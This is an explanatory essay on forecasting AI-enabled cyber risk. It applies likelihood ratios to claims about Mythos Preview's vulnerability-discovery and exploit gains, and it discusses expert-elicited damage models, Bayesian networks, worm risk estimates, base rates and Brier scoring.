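A forecaster who asked only whether Mythos Preview was "a leap in hacking" might multiply all eight ratios and get 90%. That would be far too high for discovery. It would also be too high for Anthropic's sentence, which is true only if both gains are real and so can't be more probable than the less likely gain, at 34%.

The 34% is a forecast about the improvement over earlier models, so a forecaster could accept it and still agree with Epoch AI that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws.

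### Evidence counted twice

The 92% is too high because it counts AISI's ranges twice, once in the benchmark index and once as a separate ratio of 2. Epoch AI names the ranges among the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. If the forecaster drops the separate ratio, the odds fall from 12:1 to 6:1 and the forecast falls to 86%.

The index leaves out some of the range evidence, though. It uses the average number of steps a model completes, and AISI had not published that average for Mythos Preview on its second range, Cooling Tower. The model's three complete takeovers there are therefore new information, and the best forecast is between 86% and 92%.

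Anthropic's own exploit tests are a less obvious case. Epoch AI left the newest ones out of the index because they had appeared just before its review and nobody knew the highest possible score. But the index includes SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic test on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), and Anthropic itself reported Mythos Preview's score of 100% on it. A forecaster who thinks the index already relies enough on Anthropic's own claims could drop the 1.5 as well, which gives 80%.

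The discovery column also counts some evidence twice. Companies such as Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners and also publish many of the CVEs, so the partner reports and the rise in CVEs partly reflect the same vulnerabilities. Merging them into a single ratio of 1.3 lowers the forecast from 34% to 29%. Epoch AI's verdict should not get a separate ratio in either column, since it summarises evidence already in the table.

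### How far the answers move

The starting point matters more for the claim with weaker evidence. This table counts the ranges once.

| Starting probability | Discovery | Exploit development |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 69% |
| 40% | 34% | 86% |
| 60% | 54% | 93% |

The ratios are just as open to argument. The probability for discovery is 20% if a forecaster gives the sceptical evidence more weight (0.4 for curl and 0.5 for the small models) and 53% if they give it less (0.9 and 1). For exploit development, an index ratio of 3 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 91%. The forecast would fall to 50% only if the ratio were 1, meaning that the index provided no evidence either way.

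Choosing which evidence to list is also a judgement. For example, the table omits Anthropic's crash test because the cost of its runs is unknown. Including it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the discovery forecast from 34% to 44%.

A better test would resolve more of the uncertainty than any of these adjustments. Suppose someone runs Mythos Preview and the best earlier model on the same code with the same budget, and the software's maintainers judge the findings. Suppose also that this test shows a gain 80% of the time if the gain is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and raises the discovery forecast from 34% to 81%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and lowers the forecast to 10%.

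### From benchmark scores to damage

Knowing that a model is better at exploits does not tell a forecaster how much damage will follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate it. They built nine models, each for one type of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each multiplies four quantities:

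yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One estimate of ransomware attacks on small businesses starts with ten capable criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year without AI. With a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, that comes to $102 million a year. The success rate comes from dividing an attack into steps, based on a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, on the assumption that an attacker has to succeed at all of them.

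To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine security experts how these quantities would change if an AI model could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes. In a Delphi study, the experts made estimates separately, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. A single risk model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the experts did this only for small-business ransomware. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts.

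The simulated experts also estimated the small-business model. With the best AI of late 2025, the most likely success rate was 1.6%. With AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, it was 4.4%. These figures are the peaks of simulated distributions, so they aren't comparable with the 6.4%, which is a product of best guesses. The 90% ranges, 0.4% to 15% and 1.3% to 18%, overlap almost completely, so the estimates are only weak evidence that the more capable AI would nearly triple the success rate.

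Murray and colleagues had no data connecting benchmark scores to attackers' success rates, so every such link is the opinion of an expert or a language model. Some links are strained, such as the one between Cybench and the outcome of ransom negotiations. They chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt files, but conceded that neither benchmark they used suited that step. The human experts also expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

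In two of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 appears to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts thought the tools might mislead skilled attackers. The result also reflects a flaw in the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed rare, very expensive attacks from the average.

The models also assume that attackers get around all safeguards and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Mythos Preview solved all of Cybench a few months later, so that half of the scale can no longer measure progress. The approach still helps locate disagreements, because two people who expect different amounts of damage can check whether they differ about the number of attackers or the success rate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists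 better frameworks of this kind among the things the field still needs.

### Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues' models are simple Bayesian networks, a tool that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends for AI cyber risk in general. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow means one quantity affects the probability of another, and a table of probabilities specifies by how much. When someone enters a new fact, software recalculates the other probabilities.

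A network can account for the overlap between the benchmark index and AISI's ranges, with an arrow from the range results to the index. Suppose a model with a large gain in exploit development does well on the ranges 80% of the time, and a model without one does well 40% of the time, which gives the earlier ratio of 2. Among models that do well on the ranges, suppose 70% of those with a large gain also get a high index score, compared with 20% of those without. Once the forecaster knows the range results, the index therefore adds a ratio of 3.5 instead of 6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2 × 3.5 = 7. After including the ratio of 1.5 for Anthropic's own tests, the forecast is 87.5%, between the 86% from ignoring the ranges and the 92% from counting them in full.

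Somebody still has to supply the 70% and the 20%. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, then adding real cases as they arrive. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of a certain type of attack succeed, and the forecaster treats this opinion as ten cases with three successes. Investigators then record 20 real attacks, of which one succeeded. The new estimate is

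(3 + 1) / (10 + 20) ≈ 13%

If the forecaster had treated the opinion as 100 cases, the estimate would be (30 + 1)/(100 + 20) ≈ 26%. With the same expert opinion and data, the forecaster's choice of weight changes the estimate by a factor of two.

People also choose which quantities to include and where to draw the arrows. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. They add that simple success-or-failure nodes leave out partial successes, and that a network becomes obsolete unless someone maintains it. For two claims and eight pieces of evidence, a spreadsheet is enough. A network is worth building when many pieces of evidence overlap, or when the forecaster wants to see which of dozens of inputs most affects the result.

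### Structured numbers and overall judgement

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, compared an estimate calculated from component parts with experts' direct estimates. They studied worms (malicious software that spreads by itself) that destroy or encrypt data. Two such worms had each caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009: WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion). Worms this damaging therefore occurred at a rate of about 13% a year, with average damage on the order of $1 billion a year.

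They then surveyed about 20 security experts and superforecasters, before Mythos Preview was announced. The survey described an AI model that anyone could download and that had no safeguards. With it, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could, within three months, develop the kind of exploit that such worms depend on.

The structured calculation, which combined attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage per worm, implied that such a model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When experts were asked directly about total damage from worms in 2026, their median forecast was $15 billion without further AI progress and $67 billion with the new model. The superforecasters' medians were $10 billion and $33 billion.

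Halstead and Righetti consider the direct estimates without AI progress implausible because they are at least ten times the historical average. The difficulty of judging very small probabilities may be part of the problem. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds at least $0.95 billion to the expected yearly damage. Few people can intuitively distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but here that difference changes the expected damage by almost as much as the whole historical average.

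Errors compound in the structured calculation. If a model multiplies five quantities and each is 50% too high, the result is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times the correct value. The model also leaves out any route to harm that its builders did not think of. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about which attackers would cause the damage, so their similar totals are weaker evidence than they appear.

The two groups agreed more closely on how much AI would change the risk. They estimated the yearly damage and the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, and all four medians rose by a factor of 3 to 4.5. A forecaster can therefore take the baseline risk from history and the increase from the experts. One $10 billion worm in 17 years is about 6% a year, and multiplying that by 3 to 4.5 gives 18% to 27% a year if the AI model described in the survey exists.

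### Current forecasts as starting points

Published forecasts can supply a starting probability where history offers little, but they usually need converting. Halstead and Righetti's survey put the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41% (experts) or 15% (superforecasters), given the AI model described. The reported increases imply about 12% and 5% without it. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that such a model is available, the experts' figures give

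0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 12% ≈ 18%

The superforecasters' figures give 7%. Both groups expected the capability around 2030 or later, but Halstead and Righetti now think that looks conservative. In their view, nobody had released a model that met the condition, but an open-weight model that was as good as Mythos and had no safeguards might meet it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's broader survey from May and June 2026, experts gave median estimates of a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, or 3% a year. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a third of the risk came from cyberattacks, the starting probability of a cyberattack that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage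 would be about 1% a year.

The same survey's forecasts of cybercrime look low beside the recent trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Six more years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion in 2031. Even the median expert forecast for rapid AI progress, $70 billion, implies slower growth. Since simple trend lines did at least as well as forecasters in the 2022 tournament, $87 billion deserves at least as much weight as the experts' medians. A question about total losses is also easier to settle than one about AI's share of them, which GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* predicts will remain uncertain even after the fact.

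Some events have no precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on a catastrophic attack on the US power grid, one that would leave around 100 million people without electricity for about a week. That is 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst cyberattack on a grid so far. Suppose attacks as large as the worst so far happen once a decade. If each tenfold increase in size makes attacks ten times as rare, the catastrophe would happen once in 100,000 years. If it makes them only about three times as rare, the catastrophe would happen once in 1,000 years. The base rate therefore depends on an assumption that forecasters can't test against past attacks, even before they consider AI.

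Other surveys ask about categories too broad for a forecaster to derive a probability for cyberattacks alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from "weapons & cyberattacks" above 10%, even with practical safety measures in place.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast once the outcome is known:

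Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The crowd's final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about infrastructure attacks was 4%, and the question resolved No, so the score is 0.04² = 0.0016. If it had resolved Yes, the score would have been 0.96² ≈ 0.92. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

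The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the average score works out to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

One score is very weak evidence of skill, especially for a rare event. Suppose the true probability was 4%, matching the crowd's forecast. A forecaster who said 10% would score 0.01 after a No, 0.0084 worse than the crowd, and would beat the crowd by 0.11 after a Yes. The crowd would do better by 0.0036 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.024. The crowd's average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 170 independent questions like this one.

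Scores on different questions are not comparable either. The Metaculus crowd's 1% forecast on the billion-dollar disaster question by dschwarz and will_aldred scored 0.0001, better than the RAND crowd's forecast, but the event was also less likely. The RAND score uses the last forecast before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack. An average over the whole six months would be fairer.

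### Averaging forecasters or following the best informed

Halstead and Righetti's experts gave a probability of 41% and their superforecasters 15%, which average to 28%. If the event did not happen, the two forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.168 and 0.023 (lower is better), or 0.095 on average, while the 28% forecast would score 0.078. Because the Brier score squares the error, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score. It can easily score worse than the best forecaster, but relying on that forecaster instead requires knowing in advance who it is.

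The record doesn't support a simple rule for weighting sources. In the 2022 tournament, the experts assigned more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters to the AI results that occurred. On worms, however, the superforecasters' estimate of 5%, assuming no further AI progress, is closer to the historical 6% than the experts' 12%. One reasonable approach is to give specialists more weight on what models can do, and people with good forecasting records more weight on how often disasters happen. But AISI underestimated progress despite early access to models and private test results, so even the best-informed source should not get all the weight.

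Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters both start at 40% on whether Mythos Preview brought a large gain in discovery. One sees a private test by a browser maker, the other sees an unrelated test by an operating system company, and both move to 60%. Their average is 60%. But each test had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so someone who knew both results would reach odds of 0.67 × 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 3.4, or 77%. If both forecasters had read the same test, 60% would be right. It is therefore worth asking forecasters what evidence they used before their forecasts are averaged.
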